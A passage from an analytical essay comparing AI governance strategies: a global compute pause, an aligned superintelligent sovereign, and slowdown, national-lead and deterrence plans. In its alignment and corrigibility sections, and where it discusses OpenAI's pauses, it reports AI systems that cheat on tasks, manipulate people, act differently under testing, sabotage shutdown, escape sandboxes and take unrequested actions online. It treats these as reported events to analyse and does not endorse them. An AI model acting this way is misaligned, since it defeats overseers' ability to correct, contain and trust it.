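The last column matters because training runs below 10²² FLOP need no approval. That threshold is a hundredth of the cap, so once efficiency has improved a hundredfold, which takes ln(100)/ln(g) years, a run just under it can match what the largest legal run could achieve at first. In the top row, this takes little more than four years, after which a person with 16 H100s and no permit could do such a run in a week.

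The technical body could lower the limits to keep up, but at a threefold gain each year it would have to cut the number of chips people may own unmonitored from 16 to one within about two and a half years. After that it would be regulating home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try.

So the cap can sustain a pause for a few years, and whether it lasts for decades depends on the limits on research. But those limits would be the hardest part of the agreement for inspectors to check. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of normal progress. And the calculation leaves out anything that makes a finished model more capable without further training, such as giving it more time to work on each problem.

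### Other pressures on a pause

Monitoring chips depends on few companies being able to make them. Taiwan's TSMC dominates the most advanced manufacturing, and Samsung and Intel were the only other producers in the 2023 figures that Ansari uses. China is investing heavily to change this, and experts disagree about how far behind it is. The draft tries to keep manufacturing concentrated by restricting sales of chipmaking equipment and banning research into better AI chips. That may slow the spread of manufacturing, but a country outside the agreement would have even more reason to build its own factories. Training across scattered sites also makes monitoring harder. Start-ups have already trained fairly small models over ordinary internet connections between continents, and Ansari thinks that if the method keeps improving, large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade.

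Chips also have many uses besides forbidden training. Intelligence agencies and armed forces own large clusters and won't want foreign inspectors near them, so the draft allows gentler checks at sensitive sites. A rival might reasonably suspect those sites most. Keeping chips in use also means that a government that decided to break the agreement openly would already have much of what it needed. Scher and colleagues concede that if the world dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them, a cheat might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose to keep the chips for their benefits and rely instead on quick detection and a firm response.

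Suspicion of secret projects could end a pause even if none existed. Scher and colleagues expect leaders to weigh the risk that a hidden project will succeed against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. A government that thinks there is a 10% chance its rival is two years into a secret programme might start its own as insurance, which the rival's spies could then discover.

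A successful pause would have trouble keeping domestic political support, because companies and investors would feel its costs every quarter, while the disaster it had prevented would be invisible. After five quiet years, a presidential candidate could plausibly tell voters that the danger had been exaggerated, win, and give the 12 months' notice of withdrawal. Much would depend on how vividly people still remembered the events that led to the pause.

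Progress in safety research could also undermine a pause. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a mutual pause between evenly matched states held as long as each rated the harm from losing control above 0.76. This threshold assumes that a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control. Suppose research during the pause cuts that risk to 5%. The threshold then rises to 1.21. Two governments that rate the harm at 1 would have kept the pause at the beginning, but now each does better by breaking it. They would race with safer technology than before, but still with a 5% chance of catastrophe.

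### Ending a pause

Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions: a field of alignment research with years of demonstrated success, a consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single cautious project under worldwide monitoring. They list these conditions in their discussion but not in the treaty, which has unlimited duration and no article on how to end the restrictions.

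Meeting the conditions could be difficult. Researchers would have to show that a method works on a superintelligence without building one, and the cap would keep them from training the more advanced systems on which they might test it. The draft, however, lets the technical body make exceptions for safety evaluations. Whether anyone could ever produce the evidence would probably depend on how far those exceptions went.

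Supporters of a pause also disagree about what it is for. *Against SURA* (Alexander 2026) describes a plan for a global pause that would ideally last decades. People might use the time for alignment research, for raising human intelligence, or for "fortifying" the pause so that it could last indefinitely. Someone who wants an indefinite pause has little use for an exit condition, and governments that joined expecting a temporary pause might feel cheated.

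Under the draft, the Executive Council would decide when to end the pause, and it can amend the agreement only by consensus. Either the US or Chinese government could therefore prolong the pause by objecting. A government that expected to lose the race afterwards would have a strong incentive to reject the safety evidence. The other government could wait, or it could withdraw and risk sabotage or attack. A joint project would ease this problem because neither government would have to fear being left behind, but they would have to agree on its terms long before they needed it.

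An exit rule fixed in advance might help. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a pause by a single company that resumes training if its example doesn't persuade others to stop. Irving points out that such a company has to promise to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals will do, something companies rarely do well. Governments judging whether alignment research had succeeded would have evidence at least as ambiguous and more at stake.

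*Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong on 30 November 2026, argues that a pause might never end. According to wolajacy, only two basic forces drive AI progress, Moore's law (the steady improvement of chips) and rapidly growing investment. Because investment depends on momentum and market mood, wolajacy argues, a pause would probably bring on an "AI winter", a long slump in funding, and leave only Moore's law to drive progress. The essay treats never developing superintelligence as worse than running a moderate risk of extinction.

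The first half of this argument is fairly convincing. Investors who have paid for data centres in the hope of much better AI would stop paying if governments forbade it. The MIRI draft would slow a recovery further, because its ban on research into better AI chips would also hold back Moore's law. But companies could still sell access to existing models, and the draft allows for chip replacement and modest expansion, so the industry would shrink but not disappear.

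The slump in AI development seems much more likely to last ten or twenty years after the restrictions ended than to be permanent. Katja Grace thinks there is little risk of AI development staying stopped for an extremely long time, since people are unlikely to forget about something so valuable. Governments could also pay for a restart if private investors hesitated. The delay would still be a serious loss for people who might have lived longer with the help of advanced AI.

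If wolajacy is right about the markets, the investment slump would also make a pause more stable while it lasted. With less money available, fewer companies would lobby to end the pause, fewer engineers would have the necessary skills, and a secret project would have more to rebuild.

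## Whether an aligned sovereign could be built, accepted and kept aligned

A global pause has to last as long as the danger does, despite elections, cheating and pressure from investors. Supporters of an aligned sovereign hope to deal with the danger once, with no treaty to renew. Their plan could fail because nobody can give the system the right goals, because nobody with the authority to put it in charge will do so, or because its goals turn out to be wrong when people can no longer remove it.

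### The proposal and the case for it

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defines a "singleton" as a world order with only one effective agency at the highest level of decision-making. An aligned sovereign would be a singleton, which accounts for most of its appeal. Developers would have no reason to race, since none could catch up with it. It could also stop people from releasing an engineered virus or building a second superintelligence with worse goals, and it could continue to do so for centuries.

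Bostrom also points out that a superintelligence that carries out commands would give its operator enormous power, with little protection against an operator who used it foolishly. A sovereign takes no orders, so its makers could, in principle, give themselves no more say than anyone else.

Whoever built an aligned sovereign would still have to choose its goals on everyone's behalf. The best-known proposal for doing so is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), by a co-founder of MIRI. Under this proposal, the system would first work out what people would want if they had more knowledge, could think faster, were closer to the people they wish they were and had grown up further together. It would then act on the wishes they would share.

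His simplest example is a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his volition is box B, because he would choose B if he knew where the diamond was. Now suppose that Fred is a hunter-gatherer and the question is how to program a superintelligence. He would need years of education before he could answer, and he might become any of several different people along the way. Yudkowsky describes the difficulties with three quantities:

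- **Spread** is how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is.
- **Muddle** is how far the wish contradicts itself.
- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person as they are now.

The system acts only where many people's extrapolated wishes agree strongly, with little spread or muddle and no strong opposition. A strong, clear wish of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled wish of 60%, so the system doesn't simply follow the majority. Preventing something takes less agreement than steering people towards a particular future. If human wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the system should call a programmer or shut down safely instead of guessing. It might rewrite or replace itself, so if people on reflection would rather govern themselves, it should presumably step aside.

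Critics doubt that the wishes would converge. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to settle a question about randomly generated patterns on a grid. Their wants depend heavily on where and when they grew up, so the extrapolated wishes may depend on which upbringing the system assumes for them. If so, the sovereign would find little agreement about how people should live, but it might still find plenty about not dying in a pandemic, which would be enough for the main job its supporters want it to do.

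### Is it impossible?

Coherent extrapolated volition addresses only which goal to give an AI. Yudkowsky considered that a problem of middling difficulty. He thought the hard part was building a system whose goal doesn't lead it to wipe people out by accident. For example, an AI trained to make humans smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. He compared choosing the goal to explaining why you want to fly to London, and building the system to explaining a Boeing 747.

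Some people think nobody could ever solve the second. One of their arguments comes from the theory of computation. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues applied this result to AI in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021). Suppose you had a checker that could correctly determine, for any program, whether it would ever harm people. You could take a harmless program, P, and write a new program that runs P and then harms people if P stops. The new program would do no harm otherwise, so checking it would reveal whether P stops. No program can reveal this in every case, so the checker can't exist.

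The proof is sound, but it applies only to a checker that works on *every* program. Programmers have proved that particular programs, including the core of at least one operating system, meet their specifications. The makers of a sovereign could refuse to run any design that came without a proof, so they would never need to judge an arbitrary program. The real obstacles are that today's AI systems are trained networks, which are hard to prove such things about, and that nobody has specified "good for people" precisely enough to prove that a system meets it.

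Another argument concerns combining people's preferences. Suppose Ann prefers policy X to Y and Y to Z, Ben prefers Y to Z and Z to X, and Cat prefers Z to X and X to Y. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X, so majority voting goes round in a circle. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that other voting rules have trouble too. With three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking and also meet these conditions:

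- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person always gets their way.

A sovereign that ranked every option using only people's rankings would have to violate one of these conditions. It need not be a bad sovereign, since elected governments are subject to the same theorem and many govern tolerably well. Coherent extrapolated volition falls outside the theorem because it considers how strongly people want things and doesn't try to rank every option. But it needs a way to compare the strength of different people's wishes, and economists and philosophers have never agreed on one.

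Peter Eckersley made a related argument in 2019, based on theorems in population ethics. They show that no ranking of possible future populations can satisfy certain short lists of conditions that most people find compelling. He concluded that a powerful AI should be uncertain about its objective instead of maximising one exact formula. This is design advice, and it assumes that someone could build an AI that way.

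The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy goes further and argues that people can't control a superintelligence at all. He points out that if you order an AI to disobey you, it can't carry out the order whatever it does. This proves that no agent, human or AI, can obey every conceivable order. He also draws on limits from many fields to argue that people could not keep control of something much more intelligent than they are, which is plausible but not proven. If he is right, that is a bigger problem for designs that rely on people to correct them than for a full sovereign, which nobody is meant to control after its launch.

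So none of these arguments establishes a hard constraint on building a sovereign that is good but imperfect. Even Bensinger and colleagues limit their forecast of extinction to superintelligence built with something like today's methods. The obstacle is that nobody currently has a method for building such a sovereign. Today's training might still produce good goals by luck. That chance makes the project feasible on Lawford-Smith's binary test, but not on accounts that require success to come from skill.

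### How well alignment works now

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed but mostly discouraging for anyone who wants to build a sovereign soon. In one of the better results, from September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, trained two models to reason through rules against deception before acting. The rate of covert misbehaviour in tests of one model, o3, fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the training also made the models more likely to recognise when they were being tested. Models misbehave less when they recognise this, so the improvement outside tests may be smaller.

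Test awareness is a serious problem for anyone certifying a sovereign. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, notes that recent models behave differently when they detect an evaluation, and that full access to a model's weights and training logs doesn't solve this. An evaluator could watch a system behave well for years without learning what it would do with real power.

The incidents of 2026 were worse. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) describes swarms of OpenAI's agents that coordinated to cheat on tasks, acquired resources and internet access, and appointed leaders. In a similar incident, Anthropic's agents manipulated people. The three writers campaign for a halt, so they had a strong reason to choose alarming cases, but some people inside the companies are worried too. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control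 over to AI* (Castro, 2026) repeats an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI have questioned whether some internal models could ever be safe to release.

These systems are far weaker than a sovereign would be, and their developers can retrain them after a mistake, which the makers of a sovereign might not be able to do. A sovereign launched with the methods of December 2026 seems unlikely to have good goals. Better methods could improve the odds, perhaps quickly if AI systems do much of the research, but researchers would then have to trust work by systems whose alignment is in doubt.

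### Who could put it in charge?

If somebody solved the technical problem, governments could authorise a sovereign openly, by treaty or after referendums. This looks at least as hard as agreeing on a pause, because each government would be giving up final authority over everything, probably for good, rather than some AI development for a time. Teslo finds it hard to see at what point most of humanity would consent.

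A single company or government could launch a sovereign without asking anyone else. That would be a seizure of power even if the system's goals were kind, because everyone else would lose their say without having agreed to it.

A sovereign could also come about gradually. People might let AI take over medical decisions, then budgets, then policing, each time because it did the job better. After enough of these steps, people could not manage without a sovereign they had never voted for. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, similarly fears that within 5 to 20 years people will no longer understand the finance, politics and science that run their lives. A gradual handover is probably the easiest route politically, because each step can be sensible and popular. But no one would check the goals of the whole arrangement before it became permanent.

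People might accept some kinds of AI rule more readily than others. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists five versions now under discussion: "Kemalist AI", "President Claude", "Parliament of Angels", "Night Watchman" and "God". In political philosophy, a night-watchman state protects people from violence and fraud and otherwise leaves them alone, so people would presumably give up much less under such an AI. The "God" version is the blogger Scott Alexander's. As Teslo reads him, he would be willing to tell a fully aligned AI to "please arrange the world as you see fit". His condition is that people first satisfy themselves that it is aligned, and Teslo wonders how they ever could.

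Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, asks whether even a mild version of an aligned sovereign could be legitimate. He imagines a superintelligence with a limited task, such as checking compliance with treaties. People can override it and must regularly renew its mandate, and it at least tries to do its job. He tests it against six requirements that political theorists set for authority and finds structural failures on four. He thinks better institutions could deal with two of these, the problems of keeping its powers narrow and limiting the damage if it breaks down, but he sees no such remedy for the other two.

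One requirement is that people must be able to understand the reasons for the decisions that bind them. A diligent reader can follow even a difficult 200-page judicial opinion. But if a superintelligence governs well because it thinks in ways that people can't, publishing its reasoning won't help them understand its decisions. The other requirement is what the philosopher Philip Pettit calls non-domination. On his view, you aren't free if someone *could* interfere with you at will, even if they never do, so a person with a kind master still isn't free.

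Supporters could reply that people already obey experts whose reasoning they can't follow. The philosopher Joseph Raz held that an authority is legitimate if obeying it helps people do what they already have reason to do. People can judge this by the authority's record, which is roughly how voters judge central banks. Rost considers this the most promising defence of AI rule but doubts it works for a superintelligence. Such a system might change the world so much that nobody could tell how things would have gone without it, and it could influence the statistics people use to judge it.

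His requirements are demanding, and he concedes that existing institutions don't fully meet them all. They are also requirements for a *right* to rule, which a government can lack and still hold power. People might welcome an AI that cured their diseases whether or not it met Pettit's criteria. Rost's argument therefore shows that people could accept an AI ruler that isn't legitimate, but it does little to show that acceptance is unattainable.

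### The dispute of November 2026

The people most likely to build a superintelligence publicly deny that they want it to rule. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, set off much of the recent argument with an October lecture at Harvard. He said the industry had a "silent consensus" that AI would take increasing control of governments and companies. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he explained that people in the industry share an intuition that this is inevitable but don't all agree that it is good. OpenAI published a version of the lecture, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), on 18 November as Ball's personal view.

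A week later, Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. She cited past remarks by Amodei, among them his statement to an interviewer in February that society would want AI to take over decisions on which lives depend. He has also said that people should often stay in charge even if they decide worse. An old Anthropic slide disclosed in litigation described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI had recently spoken in favor of human control without naming Anthropic. Anthropic told Axios that Amodei has often argued for human control and that it trains its model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

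Amodei answered the same day, calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will and saying that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, he opposes letting AI govern but thinks differently about letting it finish a particular task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Constantin reported in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (2026) that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with Amodei.

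Axios told Newsweek that it stood by its reporting and had covered Anthropic's response at length. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks. Mowshowitz thinks the denial matches what Amodei has always said in public, and doubts that the 2023 slide had full corporate approval. Williams doesn't believe the denial, partly because other leaders at Anthropic have been more explicit.

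Whatever Amodei privately believes, no head of a leading AI company is publicly asking for a mandate to build a sovereign, so open authorisation looks remote. A gradual handover looks less remote. Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is clear enough for an AI that drives one car, but much less clear for one that allocates hospital beds, sets interest rates and designs its own successor, since together those tasks come close to governing. Mowshowitz complains that most of the companies know handing over control is a bad solution but have no better one.

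### When nobody can undo a mistake

A pause could fail by not lasting, but a sovereign would probably keep its power because it would be better than anyone else at defending it. That is dangerous if its goals are wrong. A country that regrets a pause can leave and accept the consequences, while people who regretted having a sovereign might be unable to change or remove it.

An aligned sovereign's goals would also have to survive its changes to itself. If it redesigned itself 100 times, with a 99% chance each time of keeping its goals intact, the chance that they survived every redesign would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Raising that to 99% would require each redesign to be about 99.99% reliable. These figures are illustrative, and a capable system would presumably take great care to preserve its goals. Today's training methods don't produce a system with a well-specified goal, which is the kind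 Yudkowsky had in mind in 2004 when he thought the problem relatively straightforward in theory.

Preserving a sovereign's values perfectly could also be disastrous. A sovereign built in 1750 to faithfully serve the moral views of most governments of the time might still be enforcing slavery. Extrapolating people's wishes is meant to avoid this, because people who knew more would presumably have rejected slavery. But if the extrapolation contained an error, there would be nobody to appeal to.

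### Keeping it correctable

An obvious but difficult precaution is to build a system that lets people correct it or switch it off, a property AI researchers call corrigibility. Suppose a system expects to achieve 100 units of its goal if it keeps running and none if someone switches it off. It has a reason to disable the switch. Its designers could credit it with 100 units whenever anyone uses the switch, so that it would lose nothing by stopping. But then it has no reason to keep the switch working, or to put one in any system it builds. If they credit it with more than 100, it has a reason to press the switch itself. Nate Soares and colleagues studied proposals of this kind in 2015 and found none that solved the whole problem.

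Current AI systems sometimes resist shutdown. In May 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit, reported that OpenAI's o3 had sabotaged a shutdown script in 7 of 100 trials in which its instructions told it to allow the shutdown. Developers would want that figure to be zero before they built a sovereign, though this behavior is far short of a superintelligence defending its power.

Rost thinks there are three ways a superintelligence might stay correctable. It might sincerely value accepting correction, but this requires solving alignment first. Its design might make resistance impossible however clever it is, but no one has demonstrated such a design. Or it might be too weak to resist, but then it could hardly do a sovereign's job.

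He compares it with the dictators of the Roman republic, who received full powers in an emergency for at most six months. Cincinnatus took the post in 458 BC, dealt with a military crisis in 16 days and resigned. The arrangement worked while other Romans could see what a dictator was doing and punish him for overstaying. A superintelligence might escape both scrutiny and punishment. People could also lose the ability to take back power. A reader commenting on *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* warns that keeping human institutions in existence is probably not enough, because they would atrophy.

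Adding more overseers helps less when they tend to miss the same flaws. If three independent overseers each miss a flaw half the time, all three will miss it only 12.5% of the time. But if the system can mislead them all in the same way, they may all miss it nearly 50% of the time. Rost expects such joint failures because every check on a superintelligence depends on the same human ability to evaluate it.

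Even a system that stayed perfectly correctable would leave open who gets to correct it.

| Design | Who could correct it | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Full sovereign | Nobody | A flaw in its goals is permanent |
| Stops and calls its programmers when unsure | The programmers, early on | It may be confident and wrong |
| One company or government holds the switch | The holder | The holder can use the threat of shutdown to rule |
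| Several governments hold the switch jointly | The holders, if enough of them agree | They may disagree until it is too late |
| Limited mandate that lapses unless renewed | Whoever renews it | The mandate grows, or people can't do without it |

If one party holds the switch, it can again give the system orders, and the design loses the advantage Bostrom saw in a sovereign. Joint control avoids this, but the governments would have to agree on who holds the switch and how many votes it takes to use it, which could be as hard as negotiating a pause. A permanently correctable system is also hardly a sovereign, since it doesn't act on its own authority.

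A compromise would be to keep the system correctable for a trial period and then let it rule. But a system with bad goals would have good reason to behave well until the trial ended, and current models already behave differently in tests than outside them.

### The reverse of a pause

Governments know how to close data centres, and the main obstacle to a pause is getting enough of them to do it. By contrast, a leading developer might not need anyone's agreement to build an aligned sovereign, but it doesn't know how to build one.

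Suppose a company has a 30% chance of building the first superintelligence powerful enough to take charge, and a 2% chance that the system's goals are good and stay good. Its chance of producing an aligned sovereign is then 0.3 × 0.02, or 0.6%. Better relations between Washington and Beijing would barely change this figure, though they could do a great deal for a pause. A breakthrough in alignment that raised the 2% to 20% would raise the total to 6%. (All these numbers are invented.)

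But this calculation leaves out acceptance. If the company insisted on getting permission from the world's main governments first, and had a 10% chance of getting it, the 6% would fall to 0.6% again. A sovereign avoids the need for a treaty only if somebody launches it without permission, and a rival government that saw this coming might try to stop it by force. Anyone who recommends a sovereign because it avoids the politics of a pause is in effect recommending a seizure of power.

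## Slowdown, national lead, deterrence and light regulation under the same tests

To compare strategies fairly, we should ask of each one whether anyone could adopt it and whether adopting it would prevent a catastrophe. Slowdown, national lead, deterrence and light regulation look modest beside a treaty that governments may never sign or a sovereign that somebody might have to impose by force. People often call these four realistic for that reason, meaning that governments or companies might well adopt them. The same people judge a pause more strictly, asking whether it would still hold in its tenth year against a hidden data centre.

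### Adoption and success

Assume for simplicity that a catastrophe will happen unless some policy prevents it. Then:

P(policy prevents catastrophe) = P(adoption) × P(success | adoption)

Suppose, using hypothetical figures, that a slowdown has a 60% chance of being adopted and a 10% chance of working if adopted, while a pause has a 10% chance of being adopted and a 60% chance of working if adopted. Each then has a 6% chance of being adopted and working. Someone who considers only adoption will think the slowdown is six times as realistic as the pause, and someone who considers only success after adoption will think the reverse.

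Light regulation gets nearly full marks for adoption because the United States already has it. Almost everything then depends on whether it works.

### Amodei's plan

The slowdown that Amodei proposed in September 2026 would require companies to take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had. In 2023 Amodei saw little point in slowing down, but he now fears that within 6 to 12 months a misaligned swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hacked computers under one controller.

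His three steps need not happen in strict order, and each requires agreement from a different set of people:

| Step | Who has to agree | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | One company at a time | Under way at Anthropic; OpenAI has signed agreements |
| Coordination among companies in democracies | Rival companies and, for some measures, the US government | Several chief executives support it, but they have announced no limit on speed |
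| Global coordination | Democratic and authoritarian governments | The US and China are talking, without limits on development |

The first step is the easiest because no company has to wait for another. Anthropic started in October, when six people from METR began working inside the company. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) noted that it can require them to redact some sensitive findings. Amodei models the arrangement on bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate, and names SecureBio and Accenture as further evaluators.

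OpenAI followed in mid-November, announcing agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each works within an agreed scope and can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

An assessment that METR published on 5 November shows how such access can reveal what the public could not have learned from released models alone. METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's view that AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the acceleration, and reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop it from going further.

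But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and say where the redactions mattered, so readers know where evidence is missing but have to trust METR about what that evidence shows. Many Americans might accept that, but the Chinese government probably wouldn't if it were deciding whether to slow its own companies.

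The width of METR's range is a problem for the later steps. If an agreement had barred companies from advancing at more than 1.5 times the old rate, even evaluators with exceptional access could not have said with confidence whether Anthropic was complying, because METR's range runs from 1.3 to 3. Under a halt, inspectors only need to find training runs above the cap, but to enforce a speed limit they would have to measure the rate of progress, which nobody yet measures well. In this respect the moderate strategy is harder to check than the radical one, though companies could agree on cruder rules, such as a minimum number of months of testing for each model.

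### What OpenAI's pauses showed

Embedded evaluators can report a danger, but someone else has to stop the work. OpenAI stopped work twice in 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed computing environment where developers test models. The pause affected reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts.

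In *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, written for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 刘 (Liu, 2026) reported that OpenAI had stopped this training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Some of the work had already restarted, but the largest planned run was still on hold. A new monitoring system was supposed to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of suspicious activity and use about 20% as much computing as the work it monitored. Liu also reported that online commenters had complained that outsiders can't easily tell a safety pause from an excuse for a disappointing training run. Embedded evaluators could help outsiders tell the difference.

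The second pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a research model had gained limited internet access, and that frontier training now runs without any live connection. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that the announcement came hours after OpenAI disclosed other incidents. In one, agents found freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online without being told to. OpenAI said it expected to have to pause again.

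So a leading company can stop even while it is losing money and a competitor is growing faster, which companies often say they cannot do. But these were short pauses by one company, each to fix a fairly specific problem, so they are much weaker evidence that a company could hold back for a year to let alignment research catch up.

They also didn't stop anyone else. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* (2026) contrasted the August pause with Meta's continued push, and reported Zuckerberg's view that the real danger is the concentration of AI in a few companies. At a September staff meeting, Altman raised the idea of a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals, but Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026) says agreement might be difficult.

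A slowdown can't delay the frontier of AI capability by more than the lag of the nearest developer who refuses to join. Suppose the leaders halve their speed while an outsider, six months behind, continues at full speed. The outsider catches up after a year. From then on, the frontier is six months behind where it would have been without the agreement, however long the agreement lasts.

### The antitrust problem

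Competitors who agree to slow down may be breaking the law. On 18 September, six days after Amodei published his plan, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They argue that when rivals agree to progress more slowly than they would under competition, customers get less for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs cite as evidence of coordination that Altman, Musk and Hassabis replied favourably to Amodei on the day his essay appeared.

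The plaintiffs object to private agreements, but not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking the government for regulation. Amodei had anticipated this difficulty and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption before starting work.

This is a soft constraint, because a court could dismiss the suit and Congress could change the law, but it may still be hard to change. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator and critic of the AI companies, said there was "no world" in which he would grant them an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November also opposed a formal exemption, though they welcomed guidance from regulators.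 Guidance might be enough for talks about testing standards, but an agreed limit on the speed of development would be more open to legal challenge.

People have some reason to suspect the companies' motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to slow. In the game that Roussel and colleagues describe, the side with a lead has more reason to hold back. This incentive doesn't make Amodei insincere, but it gives his rivals a reason to prefer limits that somebody else has written.

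If Congress limited the pace of AI development, or a treaty imposed a halt, companies would be obeying the law instead of making a deal with each other. The antitrust problem is therefore worse for a voluntary slowdown than for a global pause.

### Would the extra time be enough?

Amodei hopes for an extra year or two. Whether this would prevent a catastrophe depends mostly on how hard alignment is. Suppose researchers have the same chance each year of finding a method that works for superintelligence. If the chance is 30%, two extra years give them a 51% chance of success (1 − 0.7²). If it is 10%, two years give them 19% and ten years give them 65%. Assuming a constant chance is a simplification, since more capable models might make the research easier, as Amodei believes.

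If the research takes decades, as Barnett and Scher think it could, a two-year slowdown would mostly postpone the catastrophe. It could still be worthwhile, because governments might use the time to prepare stronger measures.

### A national lead

In a national project, the government that reaches superintelligence first is supposed to use its lead to make the world safe. The US government already wants a lead and restricts chip exports to protect it. But a full national project would require it to take charge of AI development, which it has not done. It could probably do that faster than negotiate a treaty, since it would need only domestic powers and money.

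The case for success rests on four assumptions:

1. **The country can win a meaningful lead.** Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks what leading in AI means: on which capabilities, by how much and for how long? A slightly better model doesn't obviously outweigh a rival's factories, energy supply and engineers.
2. **It can keep the lead.** A spy who copies a finished model can wipe out years of work. Rivals can also learn a good deal from published products.
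3. **It will spend the lead on safety.** The government would have to slow down just when it was closest to winning.
4. **Rivals will tolerate it.** China would have to watch the United States approach overwhelming military superiority without doing anything drastic.

The third assumption is especially awkward because a government loses its lead by using it. Suppose the United States is 12 months ahead at the old rate of progress and stops to work on alignment. If China keeps advancing at that rate, it catches up in a year. If China's own AI systems double its speed, it catches up in six months. The same lead leaves less time for safety research as AI research accelerates, so a government that plans to use its lead at the very end may get only a few weeks.

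It would also need a way to recognise that its own system was dangerous, and the willingness to stop. Barnett and Scher include this among the project's unsolved problems. Bauschard adds that if AI becomes powerful enough to make every other source of national strength irrelevant, nobody should assume that the United States will still control it. This is probably the plan's weakest point, because winning the race would not help a country that lost control of its own system.

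### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, rejects the fourth assumption. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, now leads AI at Meta. They argue that a great power would see a rival's bid for superintelligence as a threat to its survival, whether the bid succeeded or went out of control, and would therefore sabotage it.

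The attacker could escalate from spying to covertly corrupting a training run, then to a cyberattack on a data centre's power or cooling, and eventually to bombing the site. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think something like this balance already exists. They want governments to make it more stable by explaining in advance what would provoke each response and by building data centres far from cities.

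Nobody has to sign a treaty, so adoption is comparatively easy. The great powers already have spies and hackers, and need only make the threat credible. For the threat to work, though, several things about an AI project have to stay true:

- Rivals can see roughly where it is and how close it is to a decisive advance.
- They can see this early enough to act.
- They can damage it badly enough to matter, and again if its owners rebuild.
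- Its owners believe that they would.

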